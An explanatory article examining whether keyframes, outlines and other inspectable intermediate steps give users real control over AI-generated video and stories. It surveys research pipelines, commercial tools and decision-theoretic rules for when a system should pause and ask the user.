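# Do inspectable intermediate steps make AI video and story generation more controllable?

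## What does it mean to control a generated video or story through its intermediate steps?

Many AI systems that make videos or stories produce intermediate steps before the finished work. An intermediate step is something a person can look at and often edit, such as an outline, a set of still images or a path for a moving object. End-to-end systems go from the user's request to the result without a step that the user can see or change.

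Suppose a user wants a 30-second film in which a woman in a red coat finds a stray dog on a railway platform. The dog hesitates, then comes to her, and she takes it home. Before rendering any footage, the system shows the user a storyboard of six keyframes, still images that fix how the film should look at given moments, here one every six seconds. The first shows the empty platform. In the second the woman notices the dog, in the third she kneels beside it, in the fourth they board a train, in the fifth the dog sleeps on her lap, and in the sixth she opens her front door. The user can accept the keyframes, edit one or ask for another, and then the system generates the frames in between. At 24 frames a second the film has 720 frames, of which the user saw six beforehand.

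Companies market this arrangement as control. When Google (2026) added start and end frames to its video tool Flow in August, it promised "more creative control". Whether the user gains any control depends on how the generator uses her six images and how closely she looked at them.

### How the machine fills the gaps

Most current video generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. Engineers train a neural network to do this by mixing noise into real clips. *VideoSketcher* (2026), a paper on producing sketches with a video model, gives the formula that recent systems use. If x₀ is a clean clip in compressed numerical form and ε is pure noise, the training mixture is xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε. At t = 0.25 the mixture is three quarters clip and one quarter noise, and at t = 1 it is all noise. The network learns to predict the direction from clip to noise, ε − x₀. To make a new video,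 the system starts with noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted direction backwards until t = 0, then a decoder turns the result into pictures. Standard models remove noise from all the frames of a clip together, so the first second and the fifth take shape at the same time.

From noise alone, a generator would produce an arbitrary plausible video. Conditioning narrows the choice by giving the generator an extra input that its output should match. *Anchored Video Generation* (2025) describes the two usual methods. For text, the generator uses cross-attention, which lets each part of the emerging video draw on the encoded words of the prompt. For an image, the system uses concatenation, attaching the encoded picture to the noisy video either as extra channels or as an extra moment in time.

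Developers can also adjust the strength of a condition. *Generative Keyframing* (Wang, 2025) explains the common method, classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one noise prediction with the condition c and one without it, and the system exaggerates the difference: (1 + w)·ε(xₜ, c) − w·ε(xₜ). When w is zero, this is the ordinary conditioned prediction. A larger w pushes the result harder towards the condition but somewhat reduces variety. Training makes the result likely to match a keyframe supplied this way, but the formula does not guarantee a match, because the keyframe is still one input to a learned prediction.

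A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) points out that the model picks its tenth token after the first nine are fixed and before any later ones exist, whereas a denoising model refines the whole sample at every pass. When a language model writes from an outline, the outline is part of the text that comes before the story, and each new token depends on all the text so far. An outline in which the dog runs away in chapter three makes that event more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and if an early sentence strays from the outline, later ones build on the error.

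Developers split long works into short units partly to reduce computation. Attention, the operation that lets each token use information from the others, compares tokens in pairs, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the length. A 30-second clip has five times as many tokens as a six-second clip and needs 25 times as much of this computation, while five separate six-second clips need only five times as much.

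Quality was the other reason. Elmoghany, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Long-Video Storytelling Generation*, studied 32 papers and found that the best systems made clips of 5 to 16 seconds. In longer videos, the characters' appearance and the layout of scenes changed. One remedy was to make the keyframes first, then generate the motion between them and join the resulting clips.

Those clip lengths are out of date. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash makes clips of up to 15 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026), but Sand.ai's MAGI-2 makes 30 seconds in a single pass. In *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026), a hands-on test by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the testers supplied one screenshot and a short prompt for a car chase. The prompt did not specify when the camera should move in, so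 the model chose the timing. Keyframes were close to a technical necessity for longer videos in 2025, but they are now optional for a film the length of the one about the dog, so the case for using them depends more on the control they promise. Working in stages also has problems. In Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation*, Yale Song and Yiwen Song name "identity drift and cascading failures" as the weaknesses of current linear pipelines.

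For stories, the argument for stages rests more on coherence. In *Incipit*, Liu and Zhao (2026) observe that decisions about conflict, character and pacing have to fit together across many scenes, and that a prompt alone leaves most of them unstated. Before generating any scene, their tool, also called Incipit, sets out these decisions in three editable layers: premises, then story beats and character arcs, then chapter outlines. They have not yet run a controlled user study, so the benefit to writers is a reason for the design rather than a measured result.

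### Keyframes before AI

Keyframes are much older than computers. In hand-drawn animation, a lead animator drew the poses that define a movement, and assistants drew the frames between them. Four poses are enough for a walk: the front heel touches the ground, the body sinks, the back leg passes, the body rises. By 1931 the Disney studio had three tiers of staff for this work: animators, assistants and "inbetweeners". From 1932 its animators filmed their rough drawings as pencil tests, which let them judge a movement before anyone spent time on finished drawings.

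Software replaced the inbetweener by storing each keyframe as a set of numbers, such as a position or the angle of a joint, and calculating the values in between. The animator chose the curve these values followed. A straight line makes a car start at full speed and stop abruptly, while a curve that eases in and out lets it accelerate and brake. Wang notes that interpolating parameters works poorly for complex, non-rigid movement and does not carry over to real footage, which has no list of parameters to interpolate. Generative models fill the gap between two images with motion learned from large collections of video.

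Much of the work is now hidden from the animator. A human assistant could ask what a pose was for. An interpolation curve is crude, but the animator can see and adjust it. With a generative model, the user can describe the motion in words and wait for the result.

### Control, felt control and oversight

In a mixed-initiative system, both the person and the software can start, propose and revise parts of a shared task. The film tool is an example, since it proposes six images and the user may replace any of them. A checkpoint is a moment when the tool pauses for the user to decide.

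Control is the ability to bring the finished work closer to what the person intended by acting on the system. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025) defines user control less strictly, as the degree to which users can direct, influence or override a system, and grades it as none, limited or full. Control is limited when the person can only choose among options the AI offers, and full when the person can remove or alter anything the AI contributed. Because this scale measures only what users are allowed to do, a user who may redraw every keyframe has full control even if the film comes out the same whatever she draws.

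Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, attribute a user's disappointment to two gaps. The first is between the best conceivable output and the best one the model can make. The second, the steerability gap, is between the best output the model can make and what the user got. To isolate the steerability gap, they generated a goal image with a model and asked people to reproduce it with the same model in five prompts, so the target was always something the model could make. Across ten image models and 554 goal images, raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, and the fifth attempt came closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

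Some of that improvement did not come from steering. Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each user's first prompt without seeing the goal or any result. With as many tries as the human, these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the human gain from first attempt to best attempt, and with 20 tries they achieved 87%. A user who keeps the best of several outputs may therefore credit her own skill for what is largely luck. Visible options did still help in a second study, in which 500 people used the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. Users who picked among variations chosen by a trained policy improved on their first image 74% of the time, compared with 55% for those who rewrote prompts. The image models in both studies are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

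Engineers define control more strictly. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) call an output reachable if some sequence of inputs leads to it from a given starting point. A system is controllable over a set of outputs only if every output in the set is reachable from every starting point. They also define calibration, which means that the output varies directly with the input. In tests on language and image models, mostly with prompts as the input, they found control "surprisingly fragile", even on simple tasks.

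Felt control is how much control people report having, which can differ from how much they actually have. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, define the related sense of agency as a person's feeling of controlling their actions and the results, and acknowledge that this feeling does not reliably reflect what the person contributed. Their tool shows its assumptions about a request, in editable form, before it generates an image, story or video. Eight colleagues from their own institution tried it for half an hour. On a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant augmented, the participants' average rating was 3.89 for sense of control and 3.22 for ownership. Ownership ratings varied widely, and one participant, who had picked from the options at every step, no longer knew by the end whether the result was what they had originally wanted. The study had no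 comparison group and did not measure how closely the outputs matched anyone's intention, so the ratings are evidence only of what participants felt.

Oversight is the ability to notice when a system does something wrong and to stop or correct it. Its aim differs from that of control, since a user who can spot and reject every film with a five-legged dog may still have no way to get the film she had in mind. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that oversight works only if the person has the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, command of her own actions, and the right intentions. They warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that isn't wired to anything.

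### Six conditions for a step to give control

Sterz and colleagues focused on high-risk systems, where the aim is to prevent harm. Someone making a film also wants a particular result. The six conditions below adapt the question to that case. They are an original analysis, not a published standard. Each condition can fail partially, but a serious failure of any one is enough to prevent the user from controlling what they wanted to change.

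1. The person can read it. Suppose the tool showed grids of numbers in place of pictures. The user could alter them, but only by guesswork. Pictures can be unreadable in subtler ways: a still of a raised hand above a dog does not tell her whether the woman is about to stroke it or strike it.

2. The output follows it. The user repaints the coat green in every keyframe that shows it, and the woman in the film wears red. Software can fail in this way through plain plumbing. Liu and Zhao disclose that when a writer edits a premise in Incipit's plan, the plan changes on screen, but the scene generator goes on reading a stored copy of the earlier premises. Characters and chapter goals do carry over when the writer confirms the plan; the writing notes do not. For the edited premise, at least, the writer has a pseudo-option.

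3. It fixes what the person cares about. The heart of this film is the dog's hesitation, which falls somewhere between the second keyframe and the third. The generator could match all six images exactly and have the dog trot over at once. Animators have long treated timing as a decision separate from the poses, because a short pause can change the whole character of an action.

4. The person can change it without unwanted changes elsewhere. The user asks for rain in the fourth keyframe. The new film has the rain, and a different breed of dog in the scene before. Joint denoising makes this a live risk, since an input meant for one moment can affect every frame in the clip. If the system renders each gap separately, it can leave the distant ones alone, but then the rain may stop dead at the next join.

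5. The person examines it well enough to find faults. In the fifth keyframe the dog has lost its collar. The picture is handsome, the user is in a hurry, and she clicks "accept". Every technical part of the system has worked, and the fault goes into the film anyway. This is overreliance, the acceptance of a system's output when it is wrong. A checkpoint can even encourage it if she takes her own quick approval for a check.

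6. Correcting it costs less than starting again. At the $0.07 a second that gen-ai.news gives for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 30 seconds of footage cost $2.10. If the user needs half an hour to repair one keyframe, she would do better to order several new films and keep the best. Cheap drafts strengthen that option. TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* puts a low-resolution draft from the earlier Omni 1.1 at a third of the standard price, and Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* recommends making three or four such drafts, varying one thing at a time, and comparing them. The same release lets users extend footage they like without regenerating it, which makes some corrections cheaper too.

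These conditions can conflict. With thirty keyframes, one for each second, the user could specify much more of the dog's hesitation. But she would also have to inspect thirty images, and a new coat would mean repainting nearly all of them.

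## How does a keyframe pipeline make a video, and where can a person step in?

Research systems that use keyframes mostly work in the same order: script, shot list, keyframes, clips, joined film. They differ in how they pass the keyframes to the video generator and in whether a person can step in before that.

### From one sentence to a joined film

*STAGE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a full pipeline from story idea to video. The user types an idea, such as the one about the woman and the stray dog. A language model instructed to act as director turns it into a shot list without first writing a separate script. For each shot, the model describes what happens and specifies camera attributes such as angle and movement. The entry for the dog's approach might call for a low, still camera and a dog that stops halfway.

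An image model, STEP², then makes the first and last frames of the shot for each entry. It receives the description, the camera attributes and the frames of all earlier shots, so that the coat on the train matches the coat on the platform. Another agent writes a fuller prompt from the two frames and the shot-list entry. An off-the-shelf video generator, such as Google's Veo 3.1, turns the prompt and the frames into a clip. Software joins the clips end to end.

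In the published workflow, the user has no input after the story idea. The shot list is text and the keyframes are pictures, so a developer could add a checkpoint after either. Editing the shot list takes almost no effort, and the change affects every later step. Editing a picture is more direct, but the picture can then contradict the text. If the user repaints a coat green while the shot list still describes it as red, the agent that writes the prompt receives both versions and has to write one description from them.

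Zhang and colleagues did not test edits of this kind, although their abstract lists "structured narrative control" among STAGE's strengths. They had 25 volunteers judge finished films that STAGE and five other systems had made from the same 20 descriptions. STAGE received 53% of the votes for the best match to the text and 73% for consistency between shots.

### Four ways to anchor a video

Many earlier pipelines made one keyframe per shot, usually its opening frame. This left the end of the shot unspecified, so the cut to the next shot could jump. In one comparison from the STAGE paper, a rival system showed a woman with her hands on her arm, then cut to her holding a phone. STAGE makes keyframes for both the start and end of each shot, so it plans the frames on both sides of every cut in advance. A film of six shots therefore needs twelve keyframes.

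STEP² stores earlier frames in a compressed memory to keep characters and places consistent. It ranks them by similarity and gives the top frame half the area of a picture, the next a quarter, and so on. These shares never add up to more than one picture, so the whole history fits, although the lowest-ranked frames shrink to almost nothing. Without this memory, the score for keeping subjects consistent across shots fell from 0.69 to 0.61, and in one example the scene changed from night to day. The video generator has no access to the memory and works only from two pictures and a prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can introduce inconsistencies within a clip.

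*Captain Cinema* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the video generator more context by planning keyframes for the entire story before making any video. The shot descriptions come from outside the system, either from a person or from a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the demonstration). An image generator, fine-tuned on keyframes from about 500 hours of film, makes one picture for each shot. It also compresses its memory by shrinking older frames. If the newest frame measures 25 units on its short side, the earlier ones measure 15, 9, 5 and 3, each smaller than the last by roughly the golden ratio. The amount of computation depends on area, so the whole history takes less than 1.62 times as much as the newest frame alone. The model picks earlier frames by their similarity in meaning rather than by how recent they are, which suits films with flashbacks.

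Each keyframe then becomes the first frame of its shot, and the video model generates the rest. In the paper's formula, the generator's input for shot k is all the film's keyframes, I₁ to I_K, and a caption for the whole film. The model that animates the train scene therefore also has the picture of the front door. This helps keep the film consistent, but an edit to one keyframe also changes the input for every shot. The team trained the image and video models separately because joint training needed more memory than they had, so the image model's training didn't take into account how well its pictures animated.

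In *SmartDirector* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the user supplies the keyframes and the times at which they should appear. Inserting a keyframe into the middle of a video is difficult because of the encoder that compresses the video before the generator works on it. The usual encoder treats the first frame as a still image, then encodes the following frames in groups, typically of four, using information from earlier frames. A compressed unit from the middle of a video therefore represents a short stretch of motion and depends on what came before. A keyframe encoded alone is a single image with no earlier frames to draw on, so inserting it among these units breaks the structure that the encoder normally produces.

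In SmartDirector's tests of this shortcut, a character's hand jumped between frames 49 and 50. Another character, copied from a keyframe at frame 96, appeared at frame 47 and disappeared at frame 50. Repeating the keyframe four times to fill a group matched the encoder's structure but made the hand freeze.

The solution is to cut the video at the keyframes. Each keyframe becomes the first frame of a new chunk, the only position the encoder treats as a still image. The generator then places all the chunks in a single sequence, where attention connects every part to every other, so the chunks do not become separate clips. The position numbers that mark time also need adjusting, because a keyframe covers one frame and an ordinary unit covers four. A keyframe therefore advances the count by 0.25 instead of 1.

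Each chunk must contain 4n + 1 frames, where n is a whole number. Keyframes can therefore be 141 or 145 frames apart but not 144, which is exactly six seconds at 24 frames a second, though no viewer would notice the difference. Another model then enlarges the video from 480p to 1080p, using the original high-resolution keyframes to restore faces and lettering. In a study with 30 participants and 500 pairs of videos, SmartDirector beat Dreamina Multiframes, a commercial system from ByteDance, with a win rate of 55% for overall quality on multi-shot videos. The keyframes in that test came from real films, television series and animations. Pictures a user draws or generates may fit together less well.

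The remaining design makes its keyframes one at a time. *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, as a planner, with the aim of making videos that obey physics better. From an opening picture and a description, the planner works out what should happen over the next five seconds. It then writes an instruction such as "move the dog beside the woman's knee and change nothing else", and an image editor applies it to the latest accepted keyframe. The planner must describe the new picture before it can accept it and give it a time. It can also try again, up to a limit of eight pictures per scene. Because each edit starts from the last accepted picture, objects tend to keep their appearance and position, but any error the planner accepts also carries over.

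The keyframes go to Wan2.2, an open video generator that normally takes one opening picture followed by blank grey frames. O'Mahony and colleagues replaced some of the grey frames with keyframes before encoding. This worked without retraining, as long as each keyframe stood at the end of a group of four frames. Wan produces 16 frames a second, so a keyframe can fall on any quarter of a second. Given two identical pictures several seconds apart, Wan tended to add movement between them, so the system repeats the picture every second to keep the scene still. To show a dog asleep for five seconds, it would use six copies of the same keyframe.

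K2V raised Wan2.2's score from 32.2 to 55.0 out of 100 on Physics-IQ Verified, a benchmark that compares generated videos with real recordings of physical events. In a separate test on one camera angle, the full system scored 56.0, and a version with keyframes only at the start and end scored 48.6. Much of the benefit seems to come from specifying how the scene ends, with the intermediate keyframes adding a smaller but useful amount.

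### Steps for people and steps for the machine

K2V makes keyframes mainly because the generator needs them to work out events that depend on earlier ones. For example, whether falling dominoes get across a gap in the row depends on each domino before it. O'Mahony and colleagues cite Yuxi Liu and colleagues, who argue on theoretical grounds that a model that denoises all frames together can carry out only a limited chain of dependent calculations, however long the clip. Making keyframes in order allows a longer chain, whether or not anyone looks at them.

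A person can inspect the keyframes before rendering, though, and the paper presents this as an advantage. Planning a scene took a median of 62 seconds, and rendering it with the larger Wan model took about 32 minutes, so a user who catches a bad keyframe avoids a long wait. The user saves little money, because planning cost about $0.30 a video on the physics benchmark, more than the $0.165 for rendering.

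In a video of a flower opening from a bud, O'Mahony and colleagues changed the colour of the inner petals in the final keyframe and generated the video again, and the new colours appeared. This single example is a favourable one, because no later keyframe had been built on the one they changed. A user who recoloured a keyframe in the middle of the stack would have to remake the later ones or accept a second change of colour when the video reached them.

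Without a person, the planner checks its own work, and its instructions include the line "Nothing checks this after you." The paper calls this loop of inspection and revision essential, but the score fell only 1.7 points when the planner wrote all its edit instructions at once, without reviewing the pictures. It fell 15.8 points when open-weight models replaced the planner and the image editor, so the skill of the models evidently mattered far more than the chance to check. In one scene the planner treated a visibly unbalanced stack of blocks as stable, and the mistake carried through to the keyframes and the video. A person who looked at those keyframes would have had a fair chance of noticing it.

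*MAViS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which AI agents do all the checking. The user types a short prompt and receives a film of about a minute with narration and music. To make it, the system writes a script, designs the shots, creates the characters, makes keyframes, animates them and adds sound. At each stage, one agent produces a draft, and others review it and send it back for revision. The limit is four rounds for the script, two for images and one for video. The intermediate steps are as readable as those of any storyboard tool, but the paper lists the ability to run without user input as a strength.

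The reviewers apply rules that suit the generators. A script should avoid setting consecutive shots in the same place, because video models redraw backgrounds inconsistently. Background consistency scored 78 between adjacent shots with a shared background and 96 within a single shot. A script should also avoid showing the same character in consecutive shots unless the story requires it, and each shot should contain one simple action. The film about the dog breaks all these rules. Its first three keyframes share a platform, the woman appears in five keyframes in a row, and the dog performs two actions when it hesitates and then approaches. An automatic reviewer could push the script away from the moment the user cares about most, and she would see only the finished film.

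Automatic checking raised the share of images that looked natural from 72% to 98%, and the share of videos from 60% to 92.5%. But the score for the amount of motion in the videos fell from 44.6 to 35.6, probably because the agents selected calm clips with fewer visible faults. Wang and colleagues concede that their image and video evaluators are not very reliable. The agents ran on GPT-4o, so newer models should judge naturalness better, but that would not establish whether a video matches what a particular user had in mind.

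*Clips2Story* (Wang, Xu and Dong, 2026) creates a storyboard designed for a human editor, using existing footage rather than generating new pictures. The user supplies clips and a keyword. Software transcribes the speech in each clip, captions its middle frame and selects up to 15 minutes of footage that best matches the keyword. A language model then chooses and orders clips from this footage, and can write narration to connect them. An editor can read and revise the storyboard before the software assembles the video.

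In the Clips2Story evaluation, fifteen participants rated finished videos and written storyboards, and preferred those from Clips2Story to those from an earlier system. The evaluation included no revising, so the ratings support the quality of the first draft but don't show how much an editor gains by changing it. The software also makes an important choice before the storyboard stage, when it uses transcripts and captions to set aside most of the footage.

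### Generating several shots in one pass

Some researchers avoid separate keyframes. *HoloCine* (2025) describes a model that denoises all the shots of a video together. Attention connects the shots, so the model can give a character the same face on the platform and on the train without a memory of earlier pictures. The text for one shot can get lost in the prompt for the whole film, so HoloCine links each shot's text to its own stretch of video. It also limits the attention between shots to save computation.

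The weaknesses of keyframe methods are part of the case for using a single model instead. According to *ShotStream* (2026), these methods enforce consistency only in the keyframes, while the content within each shot develops in isolation. *FilmWeaver*, by Luo, Li and colleagues, adds that pipelines depend on several models working together and often produce abrupt transitions. A single model also has fewer points at which information can be lost.

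Two comparisons roughly test the claim about continuity. The STAGE paper, by Zhang and colleagues, included the one-pass system CineTrans, which scored 0.62 for keeping subjects constant across shots. Three older keyframe pipelines scored between 0.50 and 0.58, a fourth scored 0.63, and STAGE itself scored 0.69. Xiao and colleagues compared their keyframe system, Captain Cinema, with LCT, which models all the shots of a scene jointly. As sequences grew from 8 to 24 shots, LCT's score for keeping a character's identity fell from 0.43 to 0.14, while Captain Cinema's fell from 0.51 to 0.42. One-pass generation thus beat most of the older keyframe pipelines on short films, but keyframe systems with good planning and memory did better than the one-pass models. Both comparisons come from teams with their own keyframe systems, and the one-pass models they tested date from 2025.

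Because one-pass generation denoises shots jointly, an edit to one shot can spread to the others. *CineCoder* (2026) criticizes current multi-shot generation because "editing a single shot alters the entire video". *Mise-en-Video* (2026) adds that many joint models accept only text, which makes precise results hard to achieve. A keyframe pipeline can confine an edit to one shot only if its design keeps the shots separate, as STAGE does by rendering each clip independently. Captain Cinema and SmartDirector give up some of this separation by sharing information between shots to improve continuity.

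Several newer systems attempt a compromise between the two. FilmWeaver generates one shot at a time. It retrieves the earlier frames that best match the new prompt, and keeps a second memory of the most recent frames so that motion stays smooth. The user can watch each shot before asking for the next, so the finished footage serves as the checkpoint. *CausalCine* (2026) also generates video in chronological order, and it accepts new prompts along the way without recomputing earlier footage. Neither method requires the user to plan the ending in advance, but if the user changes an early shot, the later ones may no longer match it.

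CineCoder's intermediate step is a program that describes a 3D scene, including its objects, actions and cameras. CineCoder writes this program and uses it to guide the video. All the shots then draw on the same world, which separate pictures cannot guarantee, but far fewer people can correct a program than a picture. *MSEditor* (2026) instead takes an existing video of several shots and applies a change to all of them in one pass. If such tools work well, users will have less need to get every keyframe right beforehand.

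### What commercial tools accept

Most commercial tools offer two keyframes, one at each end of a clip. Adobe's *Generate videos using partner models*, a help page for its Firefly service, describes fields for a first and a last frame. Users can also add up to four reference images, which are not used as frames at set times. CapCut's *The 2026 Guide to AI Video Generation Using Start and End Frames* (2026), a marketing page for Dreamina, calls the two-frame method "a standard for precise motion control".

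A few products accept several keyframes. Dreamina Multiframes is one, as its use in the SmartDirector comparison shows. According to Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 Now Live*, Luma's Ray3.2 takes up to 16 keyframes in a clip of up to 20 seconds, while Kling 3.0 takes only a start and an end frame and makes clips of up to 15 seconds. Picsart says Kling 3.0 also supports another kind of plan, a list of up to six shots with a duration for each. Atlas Cloud and Picsart are vendors writing about other companies' models, so their figures are weaker evidence than the makers' own documentation.

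On those figures, the user could give Luma all six pictures but would have to cut her 30-second film to 20 seconds or make it in two parts. In Kling, she could list six shots and give the dog's hesitation its own shot with a set length, but she would have to describe most of what happens in words.

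## When should a system stop and show its work?

A checkpoint takes up the user's time whether or not it reveals a fault. Users would have little reason to choose a film tool that paused after every shot description, keyframe and clip, but one that never paused could take half an hour to render the wrong film. In the 1990s, interface researchers working on office software developed a way to weigh the time a pause takes against the time it might save.

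### Direct manipulation and agents

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes disagreed about how much software should do unprompted. Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, his term for interfaces that let people point at things on the screen, see each action take effect within a tenth of a second, and reverse it. He wanted people to understand the display and predict what it would do, so that they would take responsibility for the result. Maes built software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and act for the user. She argued that computers had become too complex for people to run everything by hand, and said that she wouldn't fix her own car's engine even if she had a perfect interface for doing it.

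Maes also called the two approaches complementary, and Shneiderman praised some of her work. But he also described automation failing at one of their debates. Maes cited his autofocus camera as a kind of agent while a colleague was using it to photograph the event. The camera focused on whatever was in the middle of the frame, which was usually the poster behind the speakers. The colleague didn't know this, and almost all the pictures were unusable.

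Video rendering is usually far too slow for what Shneiderman called direct manipulation. Keyframes provide some of the same benefit, because the user can look at them and change them before the video is rendered.

### LookOut

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed a way to combine agents with direct manipulation, using the example of LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked on top of the Outlook email and calendar software. When the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that she would want to schedule something. The developers had first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was moderate, LookOut asked her whether she wanted to schedule something, and if it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled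 in an appointment for her to edit.

Four of Horvitz's twelve principles apply to intermediate steps. A system should use dialog to resolve key uncertainties, but weigh this against the risk of bothering the user needlessly. It should limit the disruption caused by poor guesses. If nobody answered LookOut's animated assistant, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A system should also make results easy to refine, and even a wrong guess by LookOut left the user near the right place in the calendar. When a system is unsure, it should do less, but do it correctly. LookOut showed the whole week when it couldn't identify a day from the message.

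Image generators have trouble following that last principle. The week view makes it obvious that the program hasn't determined the day, but a keyframe doesn't show which details the model filled in. If a user asks for a stray dog, the model draws one with a particular breed and coat length, in the same finished style as the details the user did specify. A rough sketch would be closer to the week view, and so would a list of assumptions like the one in Wang and Pushkarna's tool.

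Horvitz reports no controlled test of whether LookOut saved users time, so the principles rest mainly on reasoning and design experience. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found that the data-analysis tools it covered used only "a narrow subset" of these principles. *Trajectory as Creative Intent* surveyed tools in which the user drags objects along a path to edit images or video, and found that every one carried out the command as given. When a path was ambiguous, the tools required more input instead of trying to infer what the user meant.

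### Acting, waiting and asking

Horvitz's rule for when to act comes from decision theory. Let G mean that the user has a certain goal, and let p be the probability of G given the evidence. The system can act (A) or not act (¬A), so there are four possible outcomes, each with a utility u between 0 and 1. The expected utilities of the two choices are:

eu(A) = p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G)

eu(¬A) = p·u(¬A,G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A,¬G)

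The system should act when the first is larger. To find the point where they are equal, set one expression equal to the other and collect the terms:

p·[u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p)·[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting when the user wants it. The bracket on the right is the harm of acting when she doesn't. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] + [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)])

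The threshold is therefore the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the system should act whenever it is more than 50% sure.

In an invented example with the film tool, G means that the tool's six keyframes match what the user wants, A means rendering the film at once, and ¬A means leaving the keyframes to her. Rendering the right film without troubling her is worth 1, and rendering the wrong one is worth 0.2. If she makes her own keyframes, the outcome is worth 0.4 when the tool's were already right, because she has wasted effort, and 0.8 when they were wrong, because her work was useful. The threshold is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.50.

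Horvitz adds a third option, asking, which he calls dialog. Asking is typically better than taking an unwanted action but worse than taking a wanted one without interrupting. Suppose that showing her the keyframes and asking is worth 0.85 if they match her wish and 0.7 if they don't. The expected utility of asking is then 0.7 + 0.15p, compared with 0.2 + 0.8p for rendering and 0.8 − 0.4p for leaving the work to her. Asking is better than leaving the work to her when p is above 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, and better than rendering when p is below 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77. The tool should stop and show its work when p is between those two values.

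The limits move when the utilities change:

| Change to the example | Leave keyframes to the user | Show them and ask | Render at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.18 | 0.18 to 0.77 | above 0.77 |
| A wrong film costs more (0.2 falls to 0) | below 0.18 | 0.18 to 0.82 | above 0.82 |
| A wrong film is only a cheap draft (0.2 rises to 0.6) | below 0.18 | 0.18 to 0.40 | above 0.40 |
| The user is tired (both values for asking fall by 0.1) | below 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.62 | above 0.62 |

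Asking is the best choice over a wider range when rendering is more expensive, and over a much narrower one when drafts are cheap. Tiredness lowers the value of asking, which narrows the range from both sides. If the values for asking fell by 0.175 or more, asking would never be the best choice. But a tired user may not want to make her own keyframes either. If the two values for making them also fall by 0.1, the lower limit returns to 0.18 while the upper one stays at 0.62, so the tool should do more by itself. Horvitz similarly argues that leaving people without help they want does more harm when they are in a hurry, which lowers the threshold for acting.

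None of this works unless p is roughly right. When a tool gives keyframes a 0.8 probability of matching, about 80% of such keyframes should match. Liu and Zhao acknowledge that their story tool, Incipit, does not yet calibrate its confidence this way. LookOut could improve its estimates by tracking whether the user opened her calendar after reading a message. A film tool could record whether the user accepted the keyframes, but it would count bad keyframes as good if she clicked "accept" without looking.

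### Newer rules for asking

Language-model assistants face the same choice with requests of every kind. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a rule that scores each possible question separately. A question's value is the expected utility of the assistant's decision after an answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the utility of acting now. The assistant asks only if this value is greater than the utility lost by asking. A question therefore has no value if no answer would change what the assistant does next. Incipit's editable premises have this problem because the scene generator doesn't reread them.

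In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method, REVOIR, on planning household tasks. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked, by around 6 points. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, where the user could easily correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first, which agrees with the effect of cheap drafts in the film example. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so more computation alone doesn't seem to produce well-timed questions. The researchers used language models as the "users" and gave them the true intent, so the tests didn't cover users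 who are unsure what they want.

Timing also depends on what else the system could be doing. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one busy person. They assign separate penalties for notifying her, taking up her time and delaying the work. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer. A film tool that renders its shots separately could ask about the dog's hesitation and render the train scene in the meantime. Across 864 synthetic cases, their method reduced the total penalty by 18 to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. They assume that the person always answers correctly.

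### Who holds control in creative work

Horvitz assumes that the user has a goal, which the software tries to guess. Researchers on co-creation assume that the software may also change what the person wants to make. Yannakakis, Liapis and Alexopoulos, in *Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity* (2014), require both the person and the computer to contribute proactively, so they do not count a process as co-creation if the person can only set parameters beforehand and edit the result afterwards.

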